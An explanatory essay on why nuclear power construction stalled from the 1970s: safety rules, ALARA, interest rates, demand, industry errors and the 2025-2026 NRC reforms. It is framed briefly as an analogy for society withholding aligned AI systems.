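# What the stall of nuclear power cost, and what it says about withholding aligned AI

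## How nuclear power grew and then stalled

Nuclear power grew fast from the mid-1950s to the 1970s, and for a time forecasters expected it to replace coal, oil and gas. From the mid-1970s on, new reactor orders and construction starts fell sharply in much of the world. After this stall, fossil fuels kept generating much of the electricity that reactors might have generated.

Several researchers argue that the stall led to a great many deaths. Lang (2017), of the Australian National University, estimated in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* that if reactor building had kept to its early pace, the extra nuclear electricity could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths and up to 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2015. People also cite the stall in arguments about artificial intelligence, as evidence of the harm done by holding back a useful technology. *Resisted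 Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that some countries lose thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year by turning down nuclear power.

The claim is a chain with four links:

1. Caution about nuclear power raised the cost of reactors and blocked projects.
2. Utilities therefore built fewer reactors.
3. Fossil fuels filled the gap.
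4. The pollution from those fuels killed people.

Any of the four could be false even if the others are true. For instance, reactors may have become expensive for reasons that had little to do with caution, or a country without them may have built dams or simply used less power. Lang's estimate bears mainly on the end of the chain. He says he does not explore why building slowed, so even if all his arithmetic is right, it gives no reason to blame safety rules. He also assumes, without testing it, that every extra unit of nuclear electricity would have replaced a unit from coal or gas.

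### What a reactor does

Inside a reactor, atoms of a heavy element, usually uranium, split into lighter ones and release heat. The heat boils water, and the steam drives a turbine that generates electricity. A coal plant also uses steam to drive a turbine, but a reactor burns nothing, so it emits none of the smoke that harms people's health, and no carbon dioxide while it runs. Its hazard is the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive and stays hot after the splitting stops. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and radioactive material can escape.

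A nuclear plant's capacity is the most power it can deliver at any one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). A large reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW. A plant's output is the electricity it delivers over a period, usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. A 1 GW reactor that never stopped would produce 8.76 TWh in a year, but plants stop for refuelling and repairs. American reactors produce about 90% of the maximum, or roughly 8 TWh a year for a 1 GW reactor, while French reactors, which operators turn up and down to follow demand, produce about 70%, according to AI Impacts.

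Nuclear output kept rising for years after construction had slowed, partly because operators learned to keep their existing plants running for more of the year.

### Two ways to be wrong

A society can err with a risky technology by accepting it when it is unsafe, or through excess caution, which means holding it back when accepting it would have done less harm.

| | The technology is safe | The technology is unsafe |
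|---|---|---|
| **Society accepts it** | Correct: people get the benefits | Error: accepting an unsafe technology |
| **Society withholds it** | Error: excess caution | Correct: people escape the harm |

A reactor counts as safe here if it would kill fewer people than the coal plant that would run in its place, so a reactor with some risk of a serious accident can still belong in the left-hand column. This comparison is hard to make in advance, and the people deciding do not know which column they are in. The two errors also draw different amounts of attention. Coal pollution does its damage continually, as AI Impacts points out, whereas a nuclear accident is a big, dramatic event that dominates the news. Nobody connects most of the deaths caused by excess caution with a decision about reactors.

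Real decisions are messier than a table with four cells, because a government can license reactors but keep adding requirements until hardly anyone can afford to build one. This is also excess caution if the unbuilt reactors would have done less harm than the power plants that ran instead.

In AI, the excess caution would be withholding a system that is in fact aligned, meaning it reliably does what its developers and users legitimately intend, even when nobody is watching.

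### From the first reactors to the stall

The Soviet Union connected the first reactor to a power grid in 1954, at Obninsk, near Moscow. Britain followed with Calder Hall in 1956 and the United States with Shippingport, in Pennsylvania, in 1957. Most reactors of the 1950s and 1960s were small, with capacities below half a gigawatt, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

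Growth then sped up for two decades. Lang quotes a forecast that nuclear power would supply 14% to 21% of the world's primary energy by 2000, which includes fuel for transport and heating as well as electricity. Builders began work on 44 reactors in 1976, the most in any year, according to a paper from Austria's climate ministry, the BMK. After that, the number of new projects fell.

Reactors take years to build, so the fall in construction starts took years to show on the grid. The busiest period for new plants was the mid-1980s, nearly a decade after starts had peaked. By Lang's figures, an average of about 30 GW entered commercial operation each year from 1984 to 1986. In 1985 alone, utilities connected 32 new units and nuclear output jumped by 19%, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2009), the magazine of the United Nations' nuclear body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At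 the end of that year, the world had 374 nuclear plants, which supplied about 15% of its electricity.

Then the projects left over from the boom ran out. By the 1990s, only a few reactors were joining the grid each year, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor startups and retirements, 1951-2024*. Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996, according to the BMK, and has declined since.

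Three accidents fall within this period:

- **Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, 1979.** One reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted.
- **Chernobyl, Soviet Ukraine, 1986.** During a safety test, operators ran a reactor at low power, where its design made it unstable. It went out of control and was destroyed, and fallout reached more than twenty countries.
- **Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, 2011.** An earthquake and tsunami disabled the plant's cooling. Several cores melted, and hydrogen explosions tore open reactor buildings.

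Secrecy helped cause the Chernobyl accident. Hinderstein (2026) writes in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* that Soviet authorities had suppressed what specialists knew about the reactor's design flaw, and that the operators, unaware of it, did exactly the wrong thing. Hinderstein finds some of the same faults at Fukushima, including known safety shortcomings that nobody had fixed.

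None of these three accidents can have set off the stall, because construction starts peaked three years before the first of them, Three Mile Island. Lang finds that costs in the United States had stopped falling and begun to rise even earlier, in the late 1960s.

The accidents deepened the stall and spread it to more countries. Public approval of nuclear power dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and Hinderstein writes that in many places it has never recovered. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its reactors, and world nuclear output fell sharply in 2011 and 2012. Visualizing Energy attributes the long decline to the disasters, rising costs, public opposition, and the arrival of cheap natural gas, solar and wind. The part of the decline due to cheap gas can't be attributed to caution, and the rising costs may or may not have resulted from it.

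### Four countries, four outcomes

France kept building nuclear plants. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government announced a plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power, without public or parliamentary debate. Large protests followed, but they were much less successful than protests elsewhere. In 2025 France got 69% of its electricity from nuclear power, the highest share of any country, according to the energy think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*.

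Utilities in the United States stopped ordering reactors although no national law forbade them to. A protest movement about as old as the industry stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, but it never defeated nuclear power nationally, even after Three Mile Island. According to AI Impacts, new plants became too expensive to build because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, kept tightening its rules. AI Impacts is unsure whether anyone intended this. In 2023, it found that builders had finished or nearly finished only two reactors begun after 1978, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which were begun in 2013. The country still has the largest nuclear output in the world, nearly all of it from plants that date from before the stall or its first years.

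Germany took longer to abandon nuclear power. Local resistance to a plant at Wyhl, in the country's southwest, grew into a national movement and helped give rise to the Green Party. No new reactor project started after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in office from 1998 to 2005, decided to phase nuclear power out slowly. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then returned to a phase-out after Fukushima and set 2022 as the end date. Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures slightly, to April 2023.

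Italy dropped nuclear power first. In a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, between 70% and 80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three technical questions. By 1990 the country had shut all four of its plants. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, after Fukushima.

France and Italy are neighbours that had access to the same technology and heard the same news from Chernobyl, yet France now makes over two thirds of its electricity in reactors and Italy has none. Physics doesn't explain the difference. But the four cases are not equally strong evidence that caution led to missing reactors. In Italy and Germany, voters or the government closed working plants, so the link needs little further proof. In the United States, the reactors are missing because they cost too much, so one first has to show that caution made them so expensive.

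### Nuclear power in 2025 and 2026

The world's reactors produced more electricity in 2025 than in any earlier year. The World Nuclear Association puts the total at 2,702 TWh and Ember at 2,812 TWh, probably because only Ember includes the electricity that the plants themselves use. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* attributes the record to restarted reactors in Japan, high output from French plants and new reactors in several countries.

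By Ember's figures, this record output was only 3% higher than in 2010, and nearly all the recent growth is in China. Outside China, output was 14% below its 2006 level, according to an annual industry survey cited by the nuclear critic Jim Green (Green (2026), in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*).

The world's total electricity use has grown much faster than nuclear output, so the nuclear share keeps shrinking. The IAEA puts it at 8.4% for 2025, down from 8.7% a year before (Hunt, 2026, *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*), while Ember puts it at 8.9% for 2025. Both 2025 figures are about half the 1996 peak. Solar output has grown more than tenfold in a decade and almost matched nuclear output in 2025. Ember expects both solar and wind to generate more electricity than nuclear in 2026.

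Construction has picked up a little. Work began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia. That is a quarter of the number started in 1976, but according to the World Nuclear Association, only two of the past forty years had more.

Nuclear policy has changed more than construction has. Several of the countries that once turned against nuclear power are now undoing their laws against it (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026, *The Nuclear Renaissance*). Belgium's parliament scrapped its phase-out law in May 2025, although three Belgian reactors still closed that year. In June 2026 the lower house of Italy's parliament passed a bill meant to allow new plants. Japan had restarted 14 of its 33 usable reactors by the end of 2025. In the United States, Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, now called Crane, which its owner plans to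 restart in late 2027. Taiwan, however, shut its last reactor in May 2025.

Thirty-eight countries have endorsed a pledge to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Capacity was 377 GW at the end of 2025, and the IAEA projects between 641 and 1,045 GW in 2050, so even its high case falls somewhat short of tripling. The World Nuclear Association calculates that to meet the target, construction starts would have to reach about six times their present rate by the mid-2030s.

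Political will may not be enough to revive nuclear power. In March 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". But in *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment*, Nathrath notes that the recent large projects in Finland, France, Britain and the United States have all run late and over budget. Nathrath expects nuclear power to return more strongly in political debate than in new reactors.

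## How safety rules raised the cost of reactors

American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times that, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. These are overnight construction costs, which leave out the interest a utility pays while it builds.

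AI Impacts gives the same ninefold figure and adds that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those of the 1960s. It cites no direct source for either number. The ninefold rise goes back to cost data that Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus published in 2016. The origin of the 2.4 is unclear, but other measurements come close to it. IFP reports that the shortest time in which anyone built an American plant doubled, from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s. Lovering and colleagues also compared reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident with those finished before it. The median reactor in the later group took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much, according to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

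In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticize Lovering and colleagues for leaving out interest and choosing their data selectively. For American reactors, leaving out interest understates the rise in costs, because interest grew even faster than the other costs.

Engineers usually expect costs to move the other way. If C is the cost of a plant and x is the total capacity built so far, they assume that C is proportional to x^(−b), so that each doubling of capacity cuts the cost by a fixed percentage, the learning rate:

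learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Planning guidelines for new reactors assume a learning rate of about 6%, meaning that costs fall by that much each time total installed capacity doubles. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues calculated a rate of minus 115% for 107 American plants, so each doubling of capacity more than doubled the cost. Because an average could hide designs that got cheaper, they also examined the four most-built designs separately. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

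### From a rule to a bill

Some safety rules require more hardware. Between 1971 and 1978, the number of federal regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to design and build a reactor, grew from 21 to 143. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), which IFP quotes at length, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff describes the results. Builders strengthened the main structures and fitted restraints to pipes so that both would survive an earthquake. They separated main and backup equipment so that one fire or flood could not disable both. Komanoff cites an industry estimate that the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the design work. Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, estimated in 1980 that the increase in materials alone was much smaller, at 25% to 50%.

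Some of these rules filled real gaps. Designers of nuclear plants had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault. Other rules are harder to defend. From 1972, designers had to plan for a section of the main cooling pipe vanishing instantly. Steel does not fail like that, according to the engineer Jack Devanney, whose *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) is the best-known attack on nuclear regulation. Crawford (2021) summarises the book in detail.

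Quality control adds cost even when it doesn't change the part. The reinforcing steel in a nuclear plant's concrete is the same steel used in other buildings, but somebody must test it, trace it and record where it went. By one estimate IFP cites, quality control accounts for 23% of the cost of nuclear concrete and 41% of the cost of structural steel. Many manufacturers decide the nuclear market isn't worth the paperwork, which reduces competition and raises prices.

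The paperwork also slows work on site. Thousands of times at Diablo Canyon, in California, workers found two components in each other's way and could not just move one. An engineer had to evaluate the conflict, draw up a change and get it approved, which took days or weeks. Meanwhile, the crew moved to another job, set up there, and later moved back.

Rules that changed during construction raised costs even more. Regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants, a practice known as backfitting. Builders started the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1968 and planned to finish it in 1973 for $300 million. In 1974, government auditors counted 23 changes that had required builders to tear out and rebuild a component or add a new one. The plant opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. Prices in general roughly doubled between 1973 and 1981, so inflation explains only part of the increase.

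A change to one component often forces changes to others. If a pipe has to pass through an existing beam, workers may have to cut and reinforce the beam, or engineers may have to redesign the pipes, while other crews wait. A large site can employ 5,000 people, so waiting is expensive. In a 1980 study, workers at nuclear sites each lost about 11 hours a week to shortages of materials or tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. Because of the constant changes, nobody could say in advance what a plant would contain, so utilities agreed to pay whatever the work cost plus a fee, which gave contractors less reason to economise.

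The same thing happened decades later. Regulators ruled that new reactors must withstand an aircraft strike, and in 2009 Westinghouse had to alter the design of its AP1000 reactor, seven years after applying for its approval. The change was to the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in. It affected the plants at Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina. The owners of VC Summer later abandoned the project.

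Licensing also took longer. The Calvert Cliffs court ruling required an environmental review for every plant. According to Devanney, approval now takes several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. He attributes this to the incentives of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which gets no credit when a plant opens, takes the blame when something goes wrong, and charges applicants close to $300 for each hour it spends on their case. He adds that a company with a new design needs a licence to build even a test reactor, but cannot get one until it has answered the questions that the test would settle.

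### What a delay costs

A delay costs money even if nothing about the plant changes, because the utility has borrowed to build it and cannot sell electricity until it runs.

Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $6 billion, and the utility borrows $1 billion at the start of each of six years, at 8% interest. When the plant opens, the debt in billions of dollars is:

1.08 + 1.08² + 1.08³ + 1.08⁴ + 1.08⁵ + 1.08⁶ ≈ 7.9

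If the finished plant then has to wait four years for permission to run, the debt grows to 7.9 × 1.08⁴, or about $10.8 billion. The wait adds $2.9 billion, or 36%, with no additional construction. At 12% interest, the same wait would add 57%.

| Schedule | Debt at opening | Share that is interest |
|---|---|---|
| Built in six years | $7.9 billion | 24% |
| Same spending spread over twelve years | $10.2 billion | 41% |
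| Built in six years, then idle for four | $10.8 billion | 44% |

A delay at the end costs the most, because by then the utility has borrowed all the money. The actual figures were worse than these. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% of the cost of those begun in the mid-1970s. High interest rates, which had nothing to do with reactor safety, account for some of that.

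### How much of the rise came from safety rules

The older estimates attribute most of the rise to regulation. A 1980 study cited by IFP found that new rules raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), estimated that tightening rules had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost. He calculated that longer construction had doubled the cost and that increases in other costs had doubled it again, and he attributed both to regulation. Some plants ran late for other reasons, so his estimate is closer to an upper limit.

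Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes, first by breaking down the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant whose reactor design did not change between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These cover items such as engineers, supervisors and temporary buildings, rather than the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant's physical parts. The government database behind these figures lists reasons including the spread of safety rules, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale, but not how much each contributed.

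They modelled the containment building, whose direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, to estimate how much each cause contributed. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site. Another 30% or so came from research and development, mainly the redesign for the AP1000. The remaining 40% came from work that got slower for other reasons, such as missing tools and poor morale.

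The 30% applies to the rise in the cost of one building over four decades, and that building's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of the cost of a whole plant in 1976 and 1987. People often misquote this result. IFP, for instance, writes that regulation caused at least 30% of the rise in the cost of plants between 1976 and 1988. Even for that one building, the rules could have caused more than 30% of the rise, because the redesign was partly for safety and constant rule changes may have contributed to the poor morale. The true share for a whole plant could be well above or below 30%.

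The strongest evidence of a problem specific to nuclear construction is how much the work slowed. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity was falling across American construction, but five to six times as fast at nuclear sites, with a sharp drop in the year after Three Mile Island. The timing suggests that the new safety requirements that followed the accident slowed the work, though bad management could have made them costlier than necessary.

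AI Impacts is right that safety rules raised the cost of American reactors, probably by a lot. But its claim that they are the reason new plants became unaffordable goes further than the best measurements support. MIT News, reporting on the work of Eash-Gates and colleagues, describes changes in safety rules as "only one of numerous factors".

### The linear no-threshold model

Critics of nuclear regulation often trace its costs to a single assumption about radiation. Large doses clearly cause cancer. For small doses, regulators use the linear no-threshold model, under which the risk rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is entirely free of risk:

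extra risk of fatal cancer = k × dose

Americans measure dose in rem, or in millirem, which are thousandths of a rem. The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from natural and artificial sources, and a coast-to-coast flight adds about 3.5, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

The NRC calculates that an extra 100 millirem every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Over 70 years, that dose adds up to 7 rem. Dividing the increase of 0.35 percentage points by 7 rem gives a k of 0.05 points per rem, or one death for every 2,000 rem.

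Because the formula is linear, the doses of a whole population can be added. Suppose a million people each receive 10 millirem, about the dose from a chest X-ray. Their collective dose is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 person-rem, and the expected number of deaths is 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5. The answer is also 5 if a thousand people receive 10 rem each. Much of the disagreement over how many people Chernobyl killed is about whether this kind of multiplication is valid.

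No study could find those five deaths directly, since about 200,000 of the million people will die of cancer anyway. Smoking and diet vary enough between groups to hide a far larger effect. Researchers therefore start with people who received larger doses, especially atomic bomb survivors. Among them, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, the data are too noisy to show whether risk stays proportional.

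Studies of nuclear workers now help fill this gap, because they cover large numbers of people who received small doses over many years. The two biggest are the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study. Both are still running, but their published results so far support a linear relation between dose and some types of cancer, even at low doses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. These results count especially against the claim that slow exposure is harmless, because workers receive their doses slowly. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that if a safe threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem.

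The case against the model starts with DNA repair. Cells constantly repair damaged DNA, and do so more accurately when the damage arrives slowly, so a dose spread over years should do less harm than the same dose received at once. Devanney argues in *Humanity has been Twice Blest* that the model overstates cancers a thousandfold or more when a dose is spread over months and years.

One of Devanney's cases is Albert Stevens, whom doctors injected with plutonium after wrongly diagnosing him with terminal cancer. Stevens lived for more than twenty years, received 6,400 rem in total, and died of heart failure at 79. At one death per 2,000 rem, his risk of fatal cancer would be 320%, so risk clearly isn't proportional to dose at such levels. But one man's survival is little evidence of whether 10 millirem causes five deaths in a million. Devanney also points to workers and to people in places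 with high natural radiation, among whom he sees little or no extra cancer. Crawford warns that this is Devanney's reading of the studies, and that the researchers who did them did not always reach the same conclusion.

Many regulators already allow for some of this by using a smaller k at low doses, although experts disagree about how much smaller it should be. Some critics go further than Devanney and argue that small doses are good for people. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the model, largely for that reason. It rejected them in 2021 because no major scientific body supported the idea.

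On present evidence, the model is a reasonable guide at the doses workers receive, but it is unproven at the much smaller doses that reach the public. Even if it is exactly right, the risks it implies at those doses are small, and a rule can still require too much spending to reduce them.

### ALARA and the ratchet

If every dose of radiation carries some risk, staying below a legal limit isn't enough, because a lower dose would be safer. But nobody can get the dose to zero without closing the plant. Regulators therefore require exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. An international commission of radiation experts recommended an early version of the rule, "as low as practicable", in 1959. In the United States, ALARA has applied alongside fixed dose limits for about 50 years.

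How much the rule requires depends on the word "reasonably". Suppose a plant can spend $10,000 to avoid one person-rem. At one death per 2,000 person-rem, that is $20 million per death avoided. Whether this is reasonable depends on what else the money could do, and the rule sets no point at which to stop spending.

Devanney argues that in practice regulators stop only when nuclear power has lost its price advantage. In Crawford's summary, they treat a safety cost as reasonable so long as nuclear electricity costs about as much as electricity from other sources. Nuclear power can then never become cheaper than its rivals, because any saving gives regulators room to ask for more safety spending. When fossil fuels became expensive in the 1970s, nuclear costs rose with them. Coal later became cheap again, but the safety rules stayed. In Devanney's words, "the regulatory ratchet only works one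 way". Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* makes a similar charge against ALARA in Britain and Germany.

When the NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, it said that ALARA has never required the lowest possible dose. A plant complies if it has taken reasonable measures to track exposure and reduce it where necessary. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, likewise says that the rule permits trade-offs and that its opponents misunderstand it.

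In 2026 the NRC wrote that "reasonable" had gradually turned into an expectation that plants would use any available means of reducing a dose. The agency publishes a standard monetary value for each unit of dose avoided, which could serve as a stopping point, but plants generally spend well beyond it, partly for fear of penalties. This supports Devanney's complaint that the rule had no effective limit, but not his claim that the limit was the price of coal, since the official value is set per unit of dose.

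There are two further problems with blaming ALARA for the rise in construction costs. Lang found that American costs turned upwards in the late 1960s, before regulators formally adopted ALARA in the 1970s. And most of the expensive changes described above, such as earthquake supports and fire barriers, were meant to prevent accidents, whereas ALARA mainly concerns the small doses of normal operation. Devanney argues that the two are connected, because if people did not fear small doses, they would not treat every possible leak as a catastrophe, and the rules on accidents could be looser as well. That is plausible, but repealing ALARA would not by itself change public attitudes towards radiation.

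### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The United States is now trying part of what Devanney recommends. On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, aiming to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050. The executive order requires the commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider fixed radiation limits instead. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026).

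The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026. It would keep the linear model, because the commission found no alternative with enough scientific support, and it would delete ALARA. The main dose limits would stay at 100 millirem a year for members of the public and 5,000 for workers. Below the limits, fixed steps would replace the duty to keep reducing exposure. A plant that exposed the public to less than 25 millirem a year would not have to do anything more. Between 25 and 100, it could weigh the cost of a reduction against the benefit.

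Supporters say this gives companies a fixed target. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, expects little change at existing plants but thinks developers of small new reactors could move faster. Emily Caffrey, who teaches health physics at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that under ALARA people "just drove doses as low as possible". Too much protection can even be dangerous. Kathryn Higley, who heads the national council on radiation protection, gives the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose, and who may be harmed more by the heat.

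Opponents doubt that doses will stay low once nobody has to reduce them. The present target for radioactive waste water is 3 millirem a year, but under the proposal a plant would have to act only at 25. By the NRC's risk figures, a person who received 25 millirem every year for 70 years would have an extra risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 1,100. The NRC replies that real doses would be far lower because hardly anyone lives right at a plant's fence.

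The risk to workers is larger. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, calculates that receiving the full 5,000 millirem every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. Actual doses have been well below the limit, partly because of ALARA. Higley, who likes parts of the proposal, told McDermott that if ALARA is dropped, the United States may need to adopt the stricter international recommendation, which averages 2,000 millirem a year. The industry responds that plant operators have their own reasons to keep doses down, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and costs more.

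The NRC expects removing ALARA to save the industry $9.53 million a year, while a single new plant can cost more than $30 billion. The estimate may miss savings on reactors that nobody has designed yet, and the commission says it could not quantify every benefit. Still, the estimate suggests that ALARA on its own accounts for little of the expense, and that any large savings would have to come from changing the rules on accidents, quality control and licensing.

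The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment on the proposal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). In July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months, and ASNT, a professional society for inspectors of industrial equipment, reported that it could take effect in early 2027. The rule does not appear to have become final by early December 2026.

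## Other causes of the stall

Safety rules made American reactors more expensive, but utilities had other reasons to stop building them. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The agency, which compiles the federal government's energy statistics, collected the reasons that utilities gave:

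| Reason | Cancelled reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | About half |
| Trouble raising money | 44 (the only reason for 5) |
| Changing rules and slow licensing | 37 (never the only reason) |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused permission | 6 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because many cancellations had several causes. The utilities reported these causes themselves, and they had a motive to blame events outside their control, because state commissions let them charge customers for an abandoned plant only if they had spent the money prudently. This may be why the list does not include bad management.

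### Slower demand and higher interest rates

From about 1960 to the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3%, according to Koomey and Hultman (2011), in a blog post on how far the Three Mile Island accident was to blame for the industry's decline. Because reactors take so long to build, a utility has to order them for the demand it expects in about ten years. Suppose its customers needed 10 GW at the busiest hour of 1973. By 1983 they would need:

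- at 7% growth, 10 × 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 19.7 GW
- at 3% growth, 10 × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 13.4 GW

The difference is about six large reactors. Utilities usually aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than their customers need at the busiest hour. In 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed above 30% until at least 1984. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, also puts slower demand first among five reasons utilities cancelled or delayed power plants.

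Licensing even got faster for a while. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, announced that it had cut the wait for a construction permit to 19 months. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* says that the demand needed to pay for the plants had disappeared by then.

But slower demand doesn't explain why utilities cancelled reactors rather than coal plants. Between 1972 and 1982 they cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. The Energy Information Administration says reactors were more vulnerable because they took longer to build, needed more money up front, and had less predictable final costs. Safety rules contributed to all three problems. So even when a utility blamed demand, caution may have played a part, because slower growth meant that some plants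 had to be cancelled, and cost and delay helped decide which. The agency also thought that many of the cancelled reactors would have saved the country money, mainly by replacing electricity from oil and gas.

Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. The $6 billion plant in the earlier example, built in six years with money borrowed at 8%, opened with a debt of $7.9 billion. At 15%, the debt would have been $10.1 billion, about the same as if construction had taken twelve years at 8%. Part of a 15% rate only makes up for inflation, so the real burden grew by less, but the utilities still had to find the cash. The share of new capital they raised from outside investors grew from 30% in the early 1960s to over half by the early 1980s. By then most of their shares traded well below book value, so selling new ones to pay for a reactor hurt existing shareholders.

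### Too many orders and unfinished designs

The industry also caused some of its own problems. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors below cost to get the market started, losing about $1 billion between them, according to Penney's *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It* (2022). Utilities then rushed to order reactors. Major components became more expensive, and there were not enough skilled workers.

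Manufacturers used to test each larger size of generating unit before selling many units of that size. In the 1960s they began scaling up existing designs on paper and selling them without building a prototype. The larger units were unreliable and needed expensive redesigns. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission limited the size of new reactors so that the industry could gain experience. Builders also started work on some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, according to Koomey and Hultman. These plants would have needed some rework even if regulations had not changed. Penney supports nuclear power and thinks ALARA makes it nearly impossible to build, but he still puts much of the blame on the industry.

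The worst case was the Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that it tried to build five reactors using three different designs. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1984 that the agency suspended work on the first when the plant was 60% complete and had cost $2.1 billion. The agency also defaulted on the bonds for two of the others, one of the largest municipal defaults in American history at the time.

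Other builders did much better under the same regulator. The owner of St. Lucie 2, in Florida, completed it in six years, although it was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident. It cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. Late American plants could cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, according to Pielke. St. Lucie 2 is a single, unusually good plant, but it suggests that a capable builder could keep costs to about three times the level of the late 1960s. Much of the difference between $3,100 and $11,000 must then have come from something other than the text of the rules, such as poor management or a change that came at a bad time.

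Competition and cheap gas came too late to have started the stall, but they help explain why it lasted so long. A 1978 law opened the way for independent companies to sell electricity to utilities. Companies other than utilities generated 71 TWh in 1979 and almost 400 TWh in 1995. In a competitive market, investors have to pay for cost overruns that a utility could once have passed on to its customers, so they avoid reactors. More recently, low gas prices and weak growth in demand have helped push existing American reactors into retirement, according to Physics Today.

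### Before and after Three Mile Island

The American stall began before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, although many people date it from then. Forty percent of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident (Hultman and Koomey, *Three Mile Island*, 2013). Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

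Poberejsky and Gex reply that utilities cancelled even more reactors between 1979 and 1984, and that far more of these cancellations came after construction had begun. Before the accident, utilities had cancelled only three reactors already under construction. Between 1980 and 1984 they cancelled 32 such reactors. Of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident, they finished 52 and cancelled 42.

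The early cancellations show that the accident did not start the stall, but caution may still have contributed, because regulators were already tightening the rules.

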